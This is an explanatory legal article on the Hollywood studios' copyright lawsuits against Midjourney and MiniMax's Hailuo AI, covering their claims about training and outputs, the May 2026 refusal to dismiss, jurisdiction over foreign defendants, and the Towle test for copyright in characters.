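# The Hollywood studios' copyright lawsuits against MiniMax, Midjourney and other AI image and video generators

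## The lawsuits, the studios and the AI tools

Between June and September 2025, three Hollywood studio groups filed three copyright suits in the federal court in Los Angeles against the makers of AI services that turn a typed description into a picture or a short video. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company whose subscription service has the same name, on 11 June. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney separately on 4 September. On 16 September the three groups jointly sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind a similar service called Hailuo AI. In each suit the studios accuse the company of copying their films and programmes to build its service, and of supplying customers with new pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, Batman and the Minions.

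US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it, distribute copies of it, and display or perform it in public. Doing any of these without permission is infringement unless a defence applies, such as fair use, which allows some unlicensed uses. On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the MiniMax suit, so the case can continue, but he did not decide whether MiniMax infringed.

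### What Midjourney and Hailuo AI do for a user

Midjourney began in February 2022 as a bot on the chat platform Discord and later moved to its own website. A subscriber types a prompt, and the service returns images to view and download after roughly a minute of processor time. Disney and Universal state in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) that plans cost $10 to $120 a month and that the cheapest covers about 200 images. They put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at a reported $300 million and its users at nearly 21 million.

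Midjourney added video on 18 June 2025, a week after the first suit. A subscriber picks an image and asks the service to "animate" it, which produces a five-second clip. Warner Bros. Discovery explains in *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025) that the subscriber can then extend the clip up to four times, by up to four seconds each time. In late July, Midjourney started Midjourney TV, a round-the-clock stream of subscriber-generated clips.

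Hailuo AI makes both images and videos from text. According to the studios in *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), new users get 500 free credits, which expire after three days. An image costs one credit and a six-second video costs 25, so the free credits cover 20 videos. Paid plans run from $9.99 to $199.99 a month. The most expensive includes 20,000 credits, enough for 800 videos at about 25 cents each, and paying users can remove the MiniMax watermark. MiniMax has advertised the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", a slogan the studios quote repeatedly. Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025) put the company's value at about $3 billion in September 2025, while the studios cite a reported $4 billion.

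Both services have a public "Explore" page that shows what other people have generated. Visitors to Midjourney's page can search by character name and read the prompt behind each picture. The page matters to the suits because the company can see the pictures too, which makes it harder for Midjourney to claim it didn't know about them.

### How a generator learns to make a picture

Most AI image and video generators use a method called diffusion. Engineers collect a very large number of captioned pictures, add random noise to each one, and have the model predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make its next prediction slightly more accurate. After enough rounds, the model can start with a field of random dots and remove some of the noise at each step, guided by the prompt, until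 a picture remains. A video model does much the same with a sequence of frames at once. The model does not fetch a stored picture when someone types "Yoda", but training can still enable it to produce something very close to a picture that appeared often in the collection.

The studios divide this process into three steps and allege copying in each. They say the company downloads the works from the internet, filters them and converts them to a common format (which makes further copies), and then trains the model on the result. They have something close to an admission from Midjourney's founder and chief executive, David Holz, whom they quote as telling an interviewer in 2022 that it "pulls off all the data it can", both text and images. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing in which both sides set out their positions and proposed a timetable, Midjourney wrote that its models had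 to train on billions of publicly available images, and called this fair use. The studios have no such statement from MiniMax, so they infer copying from the output and from common knowledge of how companies build such models.

That reasoning is fairly strong, within limits. A model that reliably draws Yoda must have been trained on pictures of Yoda, but only the companies' records can show whether those pictures were film frames, posters, trailers or fan art. The studios also make a bolder claim, that the finished model itself "embodies" copies of their works within the meaning of the Copyright Act. Good output alone does not prove this, because the claim depends as much on what counts as a copy under the statute as on what the parameters contain.

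### Disney and Universal against Midjourney

Disney and Universal accuse Midjourney of direct infringement, alleging that it copied their works both in training and in the pictures it returns. As a fallback, they also plead secondary infringement, which is liability for infringement by someone else. If Midjourney argues that its subscribers make the pictures, the studios answer that it is still liable because it could have stopped them, profited from what they did and encouraged it.

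Most of the complaint consists of pictures. The studios typed prompts, printed the results and set each one beside an image of their own character. "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produced Yoda, and "Bart Simpson riding a skateboard" Bart Simpson. Other examples cover Spider-Man, Iron Man, Buzz Lightyear, Elsa, Shrek and the Minions. These examples show what the service can do but are little evidence of what its customers usually ask for. Midjourney replies that the vast majority of the more than a billion images its users have made have nothing to do with the studios' works.

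Some prompts named no character, and these are more awkward for Midjourney because it is hard to blame the user for choosing the character that appeared. The studios got Spider-Man from "Superhero fight scene". They also reprint results that the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published in January 2024. The single word "screencap" had produced pictures of Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa, and "animated toys" had produced the cast of *Toy Story*. The examples don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

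Disney and Universal both wrote to Midjourney before they sued. Disney's letter named the Simpsons, Spider-Man, R2-D2 and C-3PO, the Stormtroopers, Buzz Lightyear and several of the Guardians of the Galaxy. Universal's named Shrek, the Minions, Boss Baby, Po from *Kung Fu Panda*, and Hiccup and Toothless from *How to Train Your Dragon*. The studios wanted Midjourney to stop, or at least to adopt the filters that some other AI services use, which reject prompts for protected characters or screen the pictures before the user sees them. Midjourney already blocked prompts for nudity and violence, so it had the means to filter prompts. On 11 December 2024 it told Disney's lawyers that it was reviewing their letter. By the studios' account, Disney heard nothing further, Universal never got a reply, and in April 2025 Midjourney released a new version of its model.

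In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*, Midjourney responds that the studios should have used its notice-and-takedown procedure under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that shields some online services from copyright liability if they remove infringing material when its owner reports it. A takedown notice would have identified particular images by web address and given the users who made them a chance to respond. The two sides are partly addressing different problems, since takedown deals with images that already exist and the studios mainly want to prevent new ones.

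### Warner Bros. Discovery against Midjourney

Warner Bros. Discovery's complaint is organized the same way, but its characters are Superman, Batman, Wonder Woman, the Joker, Bugs Bunny, Tweety, Tom and Jerry, Scooby-Doo, the Powerpuff Girls, and Rick and Morty. It too includes a prompt that names no character, "classic comic book superhero battle," which produced Superman, Batman and the Flash.

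The new material concerns video. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that when Midjourney launched its video tool, it blocked subscribers from animating many images of the studio's characters. In August 2025 Midjourney lifted the block and announced the change as an improvement that would mean "fewer blocked jobs". The studio argues that this proves Midjourney knew the pictures infringed and was able to stop them. The second inference is much safer than the first, because a company may block a picture out of caution, or because someone has just sued it, without believing that the picture is unlawful.

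The docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* (2025) shows that the suit went first to Judge Percy Anderson, who recused himself two weeks later. It then passed to Judge John A. Kronstadt, who already had the Disney and Universal case. On 4 November 2025 all the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation to Consolidate Cases* (2025), asking the judge to merge the two suits for all purposes, including trial, with Disney and Universal's as the lead case. The cases were consolidated that month. Paramount Skydance's contested purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery may give Warner Bros. Entertainment a new owner before the case ends.

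### All three studios against MiniMax

The twelve companies that sued MiniMax are the seven from the first Midjourney suit and the five from the second, with the same law firm, Jenner & Block. They reused some of their prompts, including "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" and a request for Superman flying over Metropolis with his arms outstretched, and MiniMax's Hailuo AI produced the characters, as Midjourney had. PetaPixel's *Disney and Universal Launch Copyright Lawsuit Against Popular Chinese AI Video Generator* (2025) reproduces one of the comparisons, which shows Hailuo AI's Iron Man flying over a city beside similar scenes from the films. The prompts that the studios print against MiniMax all name a character or a title, so the evidence that the tool produces their characters when a prompt names neither is weaker than it is against Midjourney.

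The studios allege that MiniMax used their characters to promote Hailuo AI on YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and the Chinese platform WeChat. One Instagram post, marked as a paid partnership, showed viewers how to type a request for Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park, played the resulting clip, and urged them to download the app. If the studios can prove that MiniMax paid for the post, the company will find it difficult to argue that users came up with such images on their own. The studios also say that they asked MiniMax to stop, and that it did not act on their requests for protective measures.

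The defendants are harder to identify in the MiniMax case than in the Midjourney case. The studios name MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology Co. (SXJT) and a Singapore company, Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. SXJT applied for the US trademark "MiniMax". Nanonoble applied for "Hailuo", is listed in Apple's App Store as the app's developer, and receives the subscription payments. MiniMax's lawyers say that "MiniMax" is a brand, not a legal entity. The studios had allowed for this by pleading, as an alternative, that MiniMax is a division or trading name of SXJT. Since all the defendants are abroad, the studios had to plead that they have ties to the United States. The studios list the California-run app stores, prices in dollars, payment through the US processor Stripe, copies of videos on US servers, and terms of service under which disputes go to US federal courts or to Singapore's courts.

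The table compares the three suits. The information on the remedies sought from MiniMax comes from Claims Journal's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros Discovery Sue MiniMax for Copyright Infringement* (2025).

| | Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | Warner Bros. Discovery v. Midjourney | All three studios v. MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 11 June 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 16 September 2025 |
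| Plaintiffs | Five Disney and two Universal companies | Five Warner Bros. Discovery companies | The same twelve companies |
| Defendants | Midjourney, Inc. | Midjourney, Inc. | MiniMax, SXJT, Nanonoble |
| Judge | John A. Kronstadt | John A. Kronstadt | Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. |
| Case number | 2:25-cv-05275 (lead case) | 2:25-cv-08376 | 2:25-cv-08768 |
| Tool | Midjourney images, and the video tool then in preparation | Midjourney images and video | Hailuo AI images and video |
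| Claim on training | Midjourney copied the works, and did so again for each major new model | Midjourney built the service with illegal copies | MiniMax copied the works, possibly from pirate sources |
| Claim on outputs | Copies and adaptations of characters, which Midjourney displays and distributes | The same, plus public performance of videos | The same, plus use of the characters in advertising |
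| Secondary claim | Vicarious and contributory, if users are the direct infringers | Secondary infringement | Secondary infringement, with advertising as encouragement |
| Remedies sought | Damages and profits, or statutory damages; a court order; legal fees | Damages; a court order to stop | Profits; an order to stop and to bar the service without copyright protections |
| Stage reached | Discovery, under way since October 2025 | Discovery, in the consolidated case | Motion to dismiss refused, 22 May 2026 |

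### How these suits differ from the earlier ones over text

The best-known earlier AI copyright cases were about text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the copying of their books to train language models, and neither case depended on a chatbot reproducing those books for users. The New York Times did accuse OpenAI of reproducing its articles, but to show such copying, a newspaper has to get long passages out of the model nearly word for word, which can take careful prompting. Visual artists sued Midjourney and other companies in 2023, also mainly over training.

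This is much easier to show with a famous character. A prompt of one or two words is enough, and a juror can compare the result with the original at a glance. The picture also doesn't have to match a frame from a film. Neither Disney nor Warner Bros. Discovery ever shot a scene like Hailuo AI's clip of Spider-Man kissing Supergirl, but the studios say the clip infringes because their rights cover the characters wherever they appear.

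The studios make two claims, one about training on their films and one about the pictures the tools produce, and a court could decide them differently. It might hold that training on films is fair use and still find that the pictures infringe. It might also find the training unlawful but hold users, not the company, responsible for particular pictures. Book authors who sued AI companies had little output to show as evidence, so they relied far more on the argument about training.

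### What each stage of a US civil case decides

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations but does not prove them. The plaintiff must then formally deliver it to the defendant, which can be slow when the defendant is foreign. *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (Levy, 2025) reported that on 19 December 2025 the judge in the MiniMax case threatened to dismiss it because 90 days had passed since filing. Ninety days is the ordinary federal limit for delivering a complaint, but it does not apply to delivery abroad. The studios responded on 24 December and the case survived. A dismissal would have been "without prejudice", meaning the studios could have filed again.

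The defendant may next file a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. A defendant can also argue that the court has no power over it, which is a more realistic objection for companies in Shanghai and Singapore than for one in San Francisco. Midjourney has not challenged the court's jurisdiction. If the judge grants the motion, the claim fails, though the judge often lets the plaintiff revise and refile it. If the judge denies the motion, the claim goes forward, and the defendant can still deny any of the allegations and raise almost every defence it had before.

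The defendant then files an answer, admitting or denying each allegation and listing its defences. The answer identifies what the parties dispute but doesn't resolve it. Discovery follows, in which each side must hand over documents, reply to written questions and produce witnesses to testify under oath. Judges make many orders during discovery about who has to disclose what, though reporters sometimes present them as wins for one side. For the studios, discovery is the most important stage on the question of training, because the AI companies hold the records of what went into their models.

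Disney, Universal and Midjourney sent each other their first written requests for evidence in early October 2025, about four months after the complaint, but they disagreed on the schedule. The studios proposed to finish exchanging factual evidence by 17 August 2026 and to set a deadline of 21 December 2026 for motions that could decide the case. Midjourney proposed 9 November 2026 and 29 March 2027.

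The most important of these is the motion for summary judgment, in which one side argues that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter, so the judge can apply the law without a trial. The motion can resolve a whole case or a single issue, and courts often decide fair use this way. Whatever remains goes to trial. The studios have asked for a jury in both the Midjourney suits and the MiniMax suit. The jury would decide the disputed facts, and the judge would decide whether to order the company to change its service. The loser can appeal to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal trial courts of the western states. A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties, though other judges may adopt its reasoning. Many suits never get that far, and if the studios settle with either company, the legal questions between them will stay open.

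## The May 2026 ruling against MiniMax

On 22 May 2026, eight months after the studios sued, Judge Blumenfeld denied the motions to dismiss the MiniMax case. He found that SXJT, the Shanghai company, had enough connection with the United States for him to hear the claims against it, at least for now. He also found that the studios had described plausible infringement, whether the companies or Hailuo AI's users did the copying. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement".

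Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026), published on Saturday 23 May, dates the ruling to Friday 22 May. Some accounts give the date as 23 or 26 May, probably because Bloomberg Law published items about the ruling on those days.

### Serving papers in Shanghai and Singapore

Serving (formally delivering) the complaint on Midjourney, in San Francisco, was a formality. To serve SXJT, the studios had to use the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty. Under the treaty, the plaintiff sends translated papers to a government office in the other country, which in China is the Ministry of Justice, and officials there deliver them and return a certificate. China does not let foreign plaintiffs mail the papers directly to defendants instead. Singapore joined the treaty only in 2023. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a law blog that follows the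 AI copyright suits, the studios had not served any of the defendants in the MiniMax case by late December 2025.

When the judge threatened to dismiss the case that month, he gave the studios until the 29th to prove that they had served MiniMax in time or had a good reason for needing longer. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tells Studios to Serve AI-Copyright Suit or Face Dismissal* (2025) reported that he would treat silence as consent to dismissal. The studios replied that with foreign defendants the timing is "often out of the plaintiff's control". Levy reported that they had hired specialists in China and Singapore and had learned that service could take eight to 24 months.

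The 90-day limit does not cover service abroad, but a court may still dismiss a case if the plaintiff makes no real effort to serve the defendant. It helped that the studios could show they had hired people to help with service. The judge kept the case open and set a status conference for 8 May 2026.

By 13 April the defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case, sooner than the studios had feared. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, lists three grounds for the motion, none of them defective service. Under the federal rules, a defendant that omits this objection from its first motion loses it, so the service problem that nearly ended the case in December has probably gone away for both companies.

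### What the defendants argued

There were two motions, one about the court's jurisdiction over the defendants and one about the substance of the claims. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* attributes both to Nanonoble, the Singapore company. AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax* attributes the jurisdiction motion to SXJT. This fits the ruling better, because the judge's decision on jurisdiction concerned SXJT.

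SXJT argued that the American business described in the complaint belongs to Nanonoble, the Singapore company behind the app and the subscriptions. On this view, Hailuo AI's American customers have no dealings with SXJT, which is based in Shanghai, that would justify suing it in Los Angeles.

Nanonoble's motion challenged the claims themselves. On outputs, Nanonoble argued that the studios were relying mainly on 52 videos that their own lawyers had made with Hailuo AI, and that "a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright". It cited the Ninth Circuit's 1965 decision in *Richmond v. Weiner*. The argument is that a studio may make or commission as many pictures of its characters as it likes, so if the lawyers were acting for the studios when they typed the prompts, the studios had authorized the results. The defendants presumably had this in mind when they called it "ironic" that a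 case about artificial intelligence was "entirely artificial", as reported in Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*.

Nanonoble argued that the training took place outside the United States, where the US Copyright Act does not apply. The defendants also said that the studios had not plausibly alleged that they held valid, registered copyrights in the characters, as opposed to the films and programmes in which the characters appear. Finally, Nanonoble argued that the contributory infringement claim failed under the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Cox*, which narrowed liability for intentionally causing or helping someone else's infringement.

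Fair use was not among the grounds. The defence depends heavily on evidence, so a defendant can rarely win on it before the parties have exchanged any.

AI Law Wiki (2026) lists a hearing on the motions for 29 May. If that date is right, the judge ruled a week before the hearing, presumably on the written arguments alone. He was dismissive of the defendants' arguments, writing that there were many of them and that they missed the forest for the trees.

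### Jurisdiction over a company in Shanghai

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. A company can always be sued where it is incorporated or headquartered. Anywhere else, the court needs a link between the defendant, the place and the claim. A federal court in Los Angeles would normally look for a link to California.

This means a Shanghai business could sell in all fifty states, but too little in any one of them for that state's courts to have power over it. When no state's courts have power over a defendant and the claim arises under federal law, as copyright claims do, Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure says the court may count the defendant's contacts with the United States as a whole. To avoid the rule in the Ninth Circuit, a defendant has to name a state where the plaintiff could have sued it instead, which foreign companies seldom want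 to do. The studios relied on Rule 4(k)(2) from the start.

A defendant's contacts with the United States count only if it deliberately aimed its activities at the country or took advantage of doing business there, and if the plaintiff's claim arises from or relates to those activities. If the plaintiff shows both, the defendant can still object that a trial in the United States would be unreasonable.

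Besides the dollar prices and US payment processor already described, the studios allege in *Disney v. Minimax* that MiniMax accepted California jurisdiction when it signed up to distribute the app through Apple and Google. They also say that it registered its web address through the US company GoDaddy and held an event with fal.ai, a Californian AI company. According to the studios, MiniMax uses Cloudflare, a San Francisco company that keeps temporary copies of web files on servers near the people who request them, so when a subscriber in the United States requests an infringing video, a copy ends up on a nearby server.

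The list's weakness is that the studios attribute nearly everything on it to "MiniMax", as though the three defendants were one company. SXJT challenged this directly in its motion. The trademark application was harder for SXJT to disown because SXJT had filed it in its own name.

An applicant for a US trademark has to tell the US Patent and Trademark Office what it plans to sell under the name. The studios say the MINIMAX filings cover artificial intelligence services, audiovisual streaming, and film and television production. SXJT had therefore told a federal agency that it planned to do business in the United States under that name, in products close to the one at issue in the suit. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Blumenfeld held that this was enough for a prima facie showing of jurisdiction. The short summary in Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) also attributes the result to the trademark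 filings.

When a judge decides jurisdiction on written submissions, without hearing witnesses, the plaintiff only has to make a "prima facie" case, which means offering facts that would be sufficient if true. The judge resolves conflicts in the evidence in the plaintiff's favour. MLex quotes the judge in this case as saying that the record held "competing evidence", which he had to resolve for the studios "at this stage". At a later hearing or at trial, the studios would have to prove the facts on the balance of the evidence.

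I would not lean heavily on the trademark point alone, and a comparison shows why.

In June 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, also relied on trademark filings to find jurisdiction over a foreign company under Rule 4(k)(2). IP Update's *Rule 4(k)(2)* reports that Polygroup Macau, a holding company based in the British Virgin Islands, had obtained more than 60 US trademark registrations, some for names nearly identical to that of a Georgia water park, whose owner sued it for trademark infringement. The registrations were both Polygroup's contact with the United States and the subject of the lawsuit. SXJT's filings are applications, and the studios are suing over copied films and characters, so the filings are less closely linked to the claim.

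The studios would have a stronger case if they could prove that SXJT built Hailuo AI's models or ran the service for American customers. They already have a little evidence, a page from MiniMax's website on which MiniMax identifies itself as the developer of Hailuo AI, and they allege that MiniMax is a division or subsidiary of SXJT. Company records and testimony could show whether SXJT played either role. If SXJT is no longer a defendant, the studios will be left with Nanonoble, which may not hold the training records.

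### The characters and the pictures

The judge quickly rejected the objection about ownership. He cited the Ninth Circuit's decision in *DC Comics v. Towle* for the rule that copyright in a work also protects "sufficiently distinctive" elements within it, such as comic book characters. He found that the complaint identified dozens of well-known characters that met this standard. The studios had described their characters one at a time, down to Homer Simpson's two strands of hair, and alleged that their registrations for the films and programmes also cover the characters.

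The judge held that the sample outputs in the complaint "plausibly establish[ed] that Hailuo AI readily produces infringing images when prompted". He called them "near perfect likenesses" and reproduced one in his order. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* identifies it as the picture of R2-D2 and C-3PO, which the studios obtained by asking for the two robots "walking near a spaceship, movie scene".

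This partly answers Nanonoble's point about the lawyers. Even if a video requested by a studio's lawyer is not itself an infringement, a judge can reasonably infer from it that a paying customer who makes the same request gets much the same video. That inference is enough for a claim to proceed, but at trial the studios will need to show actual infringements. The number of works involved will affect how much they can recover.

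The complaint contains some evidence of that kind. Aaron Moss of the blog Copyright Lately, quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, pointed to the videos that Hailuo AI's subscribers had posted. They include a Batman clip on Reddit, clips of the Minions and Shrek on TikTok, and a YouTube video in which Superman rescues a little girl from a fire in California. Hailuo AI's public Explore page displays more. In Getty Images' English lawsuit against the image generator company Stability AI, the judge similarly questioned how much weight to give pictures that Getty had generated itself, compared with those that users had made "in the wild".

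The judge also allowed the training claim to proceed. The studios had inferred training from the outputs, which often contain costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt never mentioned. They argued that if someone asks only for "Minions" and also gets the goggles and overalls, the model must have learned those details somewhere. The studios add that Hailuo AI's terms of use indicate that MiniMax trains on the videos it makes for subscribers. If so, an infringing clip of Spider-Man might itself become training material, though the studios plead this "on information and belief", the usual phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove.

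### The adverts and the paid partnerships

As a fallback, the studios claim that MiniMax is responsible for its users' infringement. The judge found that the defendants had taken affirmative steps to induce infringement by advertising Hailuo AI with the studios' characters, and that this was enough to plead contributory infringement. Inducement, which means actively encouraging others to infringe, is one way to prove the intent that contributory infringement requires.

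The adverts in *Disney v. Minimax* date from November 2024 to the summer of 2025. The table shows some of them, with the audience figures the studios report.

| Date | Where it appeared | Characters shown | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Hailuo AI's TikTok account | Spider-Man | 20,100 views, 1,187 likes |
| 18 November 2024 | Hailuo AI's YouTube channel | Deadpool, Batman, the Joker, Iron Man, Wonder Woman and others | None given |
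| 30 January 2025 | Instagram, posted jointly with a video maker | The Minions | Over 18,600 likes |
| 1 April 2025 | Instagram, posted jointly with a video maker | Superman | 1,761 likes |
| 19 May 2025 | Instagram, marked as a paid partnership | Iron Man, Deadpool, Groot, Rocket Raccoon, Spider-Man and Supergirl | None given |
| 18 June 2025 | Instagram, posted jointly with a video maker | Batman | Over 2,500 likes |
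| No date given | MiniMax's WeChat account | Buzz Lightyear and Olaf | None given |

Most of these only show the characters. A viewer might infer from the YouTube video "Superheroes will heal your soul" that Hailuo AI can draw superheroes, but nobody in it tells the viewer to make one. The paid partnership post of 19 May 2025, with Spider-Man and Supergirl in the park, is much more damaging because it tells viewers to "just type what you want" and shows them how. Offit Kurman, another law firm, describes such posts as sponsored tutorials. Few examples of encouragement could be clearer, assuming the studios can prove that MiniMax paid for the post and knew what it would contain.

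The line between MiniMax's promoters and its ordinary customers is less clear than the studios suggest. They attribute to a subscriber an Instagram post of 20 April 2025 that shows Spider-Man and invites people to try Hailuo AI. The same account had shared a clip of the Hulk jointly with Hailuo AI's official account that February, and it published the paid partnership a month later. A second account, which posted an advert with Bart and Marge Simpson in June, had made a joint post with Hailuo AI in March. If MiniMax was paying these people throughout, the posts are stronger evidence of inducement and weaker evidence of what customers do on their own. Contracts and payment records would show whether it was paying them.

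The studios' lawyers had also warned MiniMax in a letter on 27 August 2025, which listed dozens of characters, from Bart Simpson to Toothless the dragon. By the studios' account, MiniMax gave no substantive reply, left the videos on its social media accounts and Explore page, and kept producing new ones. The studios sued 20 days after sending the letter, which gave the Shanghai company little time to build a filter. The letter mainly helps prove that MiniMax knew about the problem from then on, while the adverts are evidence of what it wanted its users to do.

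The studios had also pleaded vicarious infringement, which means profiting from infringement that one could have stopped. They put it in the same count of the complaint as contributory infringement, and a count survives if any one theory behind it is plausible. Loeb & Loeb mention only the contributory theory in their account of the ruling, so the judge may not have needed to rule on the vicarious one.

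### Training outside the United States

Nanonoble's argument about foreign training may be its best one. It rests on *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe*, a 1994 decision by an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit that binds Judge Blumenfeld. The producers of the Beatles' animated film *Yellow Submarine* sued its distributors, including Warner Bros., claiming they had no right to sell it on videocassette in the United States or abroad. The producers argued that the distributors had infringed in the United States by authorizing the foreign sales from there. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument and held that US copyright law does not reach copying or distribution that takes place entirely in other countries, even if a company authorizes it from an American office.

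Training involves making copies, and under this argument, the country where MiniMax made them determines which law applies. Nanonoble says the training took place outside the United States, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. If MiniMax made every copy abroad, the studios' claim about training falls under another country's copyright law, however many films the company used. Getty Images had the same difficulty in its English case and dropped its training claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

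Coverage of the ruling does not record how the studios answered *Subafilms* in their written opposition. Their complaint describes three stages of training but does not specify where any of them took place. The studios could try to prove that some of the copying occurred in the United States, for example if MiniMax rented servers there to collect or process the videos. The Ninth Circuit has also allowed a copyright owner to recover foreign profits that result from a complete act of infringement inside the United States, so one domestic copy could be worth a lot. The studios' claim that the finished model "embodies" copies of their works might also help. If that is correct and MiniMax keeps the model on US servers, there is a copy in the United States wherever the training was done. All of these arguments depend on facts that the studios do not yet have.

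The argument is much weaker against the outputs. A subscriber in Los Angeles who asks for Darth Vader receives the video in Los Angeles, and the studios say Cloudflare stores a copy nearby. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Polish broadcaster infringed copyright in the United States when it streamed programmes from Poland to American viewers. That decision does not bind a Californian court, but its reasoning applies easily to a video service in Shanghai or Singapore.

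Judge Blumenfeld does not appear to have decided the point. Loeb & Loeb report that he found the training claim plausible, and they mention no ruling on where the training happened. He may have left the question alone because he had to work from the facts in the complaint, which does not place the training abroad. The defendants can raise *Subafilms* again once there is evidence of where their computers are. If they win on it, the studios could lose the training claim but keep the claims about outputs and advertising.

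### The case since the ruling

The defendants have no automatic right to appeal yet, because the order does not end the case. Without special permission, they must wait for a final judgment. SXJT can ask the judge to reconsider jurisdiction on a fuller record, and it can still raise its objection in a later appeal.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Nanonoble has since filed its answer to the complaint and two counterclaims. Nanonoble accuses the studios of breaking Hailuo AI's terms of use when they generated their sample videos, and argues that the same terms require the studios to indemnify it if it loses the suit. This puts Nanonoble in a slightly awkward position on jurisdiction, because the studios had already cited the terms' clause on US federal courts as one of their reasons for suing in the United States.

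No court has yet found that either company infringed any copyright, and the judge has not considered whether fair use would excuse the training or the outputs. Deciding those questions will require evidence about how MiniMax built Hailuo AI and who ran it. No trial date has been reported.

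## Copyright in a character

Copyright usually protects a whole work, such as a film or a comic book, but the studios are also suing over scenes that they never filmed or drew. According to *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP* in the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review, Warner Bros. Discovery's evidence against Midjourney includes a picture of Batman with R2-D2 on a planet from *Star Wars*. The two characters belong to rival studios, and each studio can sue over its character's appearance in the picture only if copyright protects the character as well as the scenes in which it has appeared.

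The Copyright Act does not list characters among the things it protects. Courts treat a character as part of the work that contains it, so someone who copies a distinctive enough character infringes the copyright in the film or comic, even if they copy nothing else.

### The Batmobile test

US courts have protected characters in pictures more readily than characters in books. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand wrote that "the less developed the characters, the less they can be copyrighted" (quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *The Batmobile Is Copyrightable*). The Ninth Circuit suggested in 1954 that literary characters ordinarily had no copyright protection. In 1978 it took a different view of comic-book characters, when Disney sued the makers of underground comics that showed its characters having sex and taking drugs. A drawing shows what a character looks like, so it is more likely to contain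 expression that a court can identify and protect.

The current test comes from Judge Sandra Ikuta's opinion in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle ran a business called Gotham Garage, which built replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film and sold them for about $90,000 each. DC Comics sued him, and the Ninth Circuit held that the car was a character. Under the test, copyright protects a character in a comic, programme or film if it meets three conditions:

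1. It generally has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
2. It is "sufficiently delineated" to be recognizable as the same character whenever it appears. Its traits must be consistent, though its appearance may change.
3. It is "especially distinctive" and contains some unique elements of expression. A stock character does not qualify.

The Batmobile met all three requirements. It had appeared both in drawings and as a real car. Since 1941 it had almost always looked like a bat, carried the latest weapons and helped Batman fight crime, and it had its own name. Towle pointed out that a 1988 comic showed it as an armoured tank. Ikuta compared this to James Bond changing from swimming trunks into a tuxedo, which does not make him a different character.

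The Minions should pass the test comfortably, even though there are many of them and they aren't identical. They easily meet the first condition, since they have bodies on screen and a role in the story as the army of the villain Gru. On the second, the studios write in *Disney v. Minimax* that Minions are yellow and capsule-shaped, with black gloves, metal goggles and no visible nose or ears. Some have one eye and some have two, and a few have hair, but these differences are smaller than the one between a car and a tank. The studios give much less detail about how Minions behave, but they could easily add it from the films, in which the Minions babble, bungle and look for a villain to serve. The Minions are also distinctive. Henchmen are stock characters and nobody owns the colour yellow, but no standard henchman looks like a Minion.

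Not every character qualifies for copyright protection. The Ninth Circuit has refused it to a masked magician in ordinary magician's clothes. In 2020 it applied the test to the Moodsters, five creatures that each stood for an emotion and had a matching colour. Business Law Today's *InsideOut* describes how their creator sued Disney over the film *Inside Out*. She lost because the creatures' looks, names and traits had changed between versions, and because a colour for each emotion is only an idea. Disney therefore benefited from a strict reading of the test it now relies on. Universal also won as the defendant in Judge Hand's 1930 case.

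Towle wanted a jury to decide whether the Batmobile was distinctive. The Ninth Circuit held that a judge could decide this because nobody disputed the facts about the car. A judge could likewise decide before trial whether the best-known characters in the present suits are distinctive.

### Who owns the characters

In their case on outputs, the studios argue that they own valid copyrights in registered films, programmes and comics, that those works contain distinctive characters, and that the AI tools' outputs reproduce the protected features of those characters. If all three claims are true, the outputs infringe unless a defence applies, but a court must still decide who is responsible for making them.

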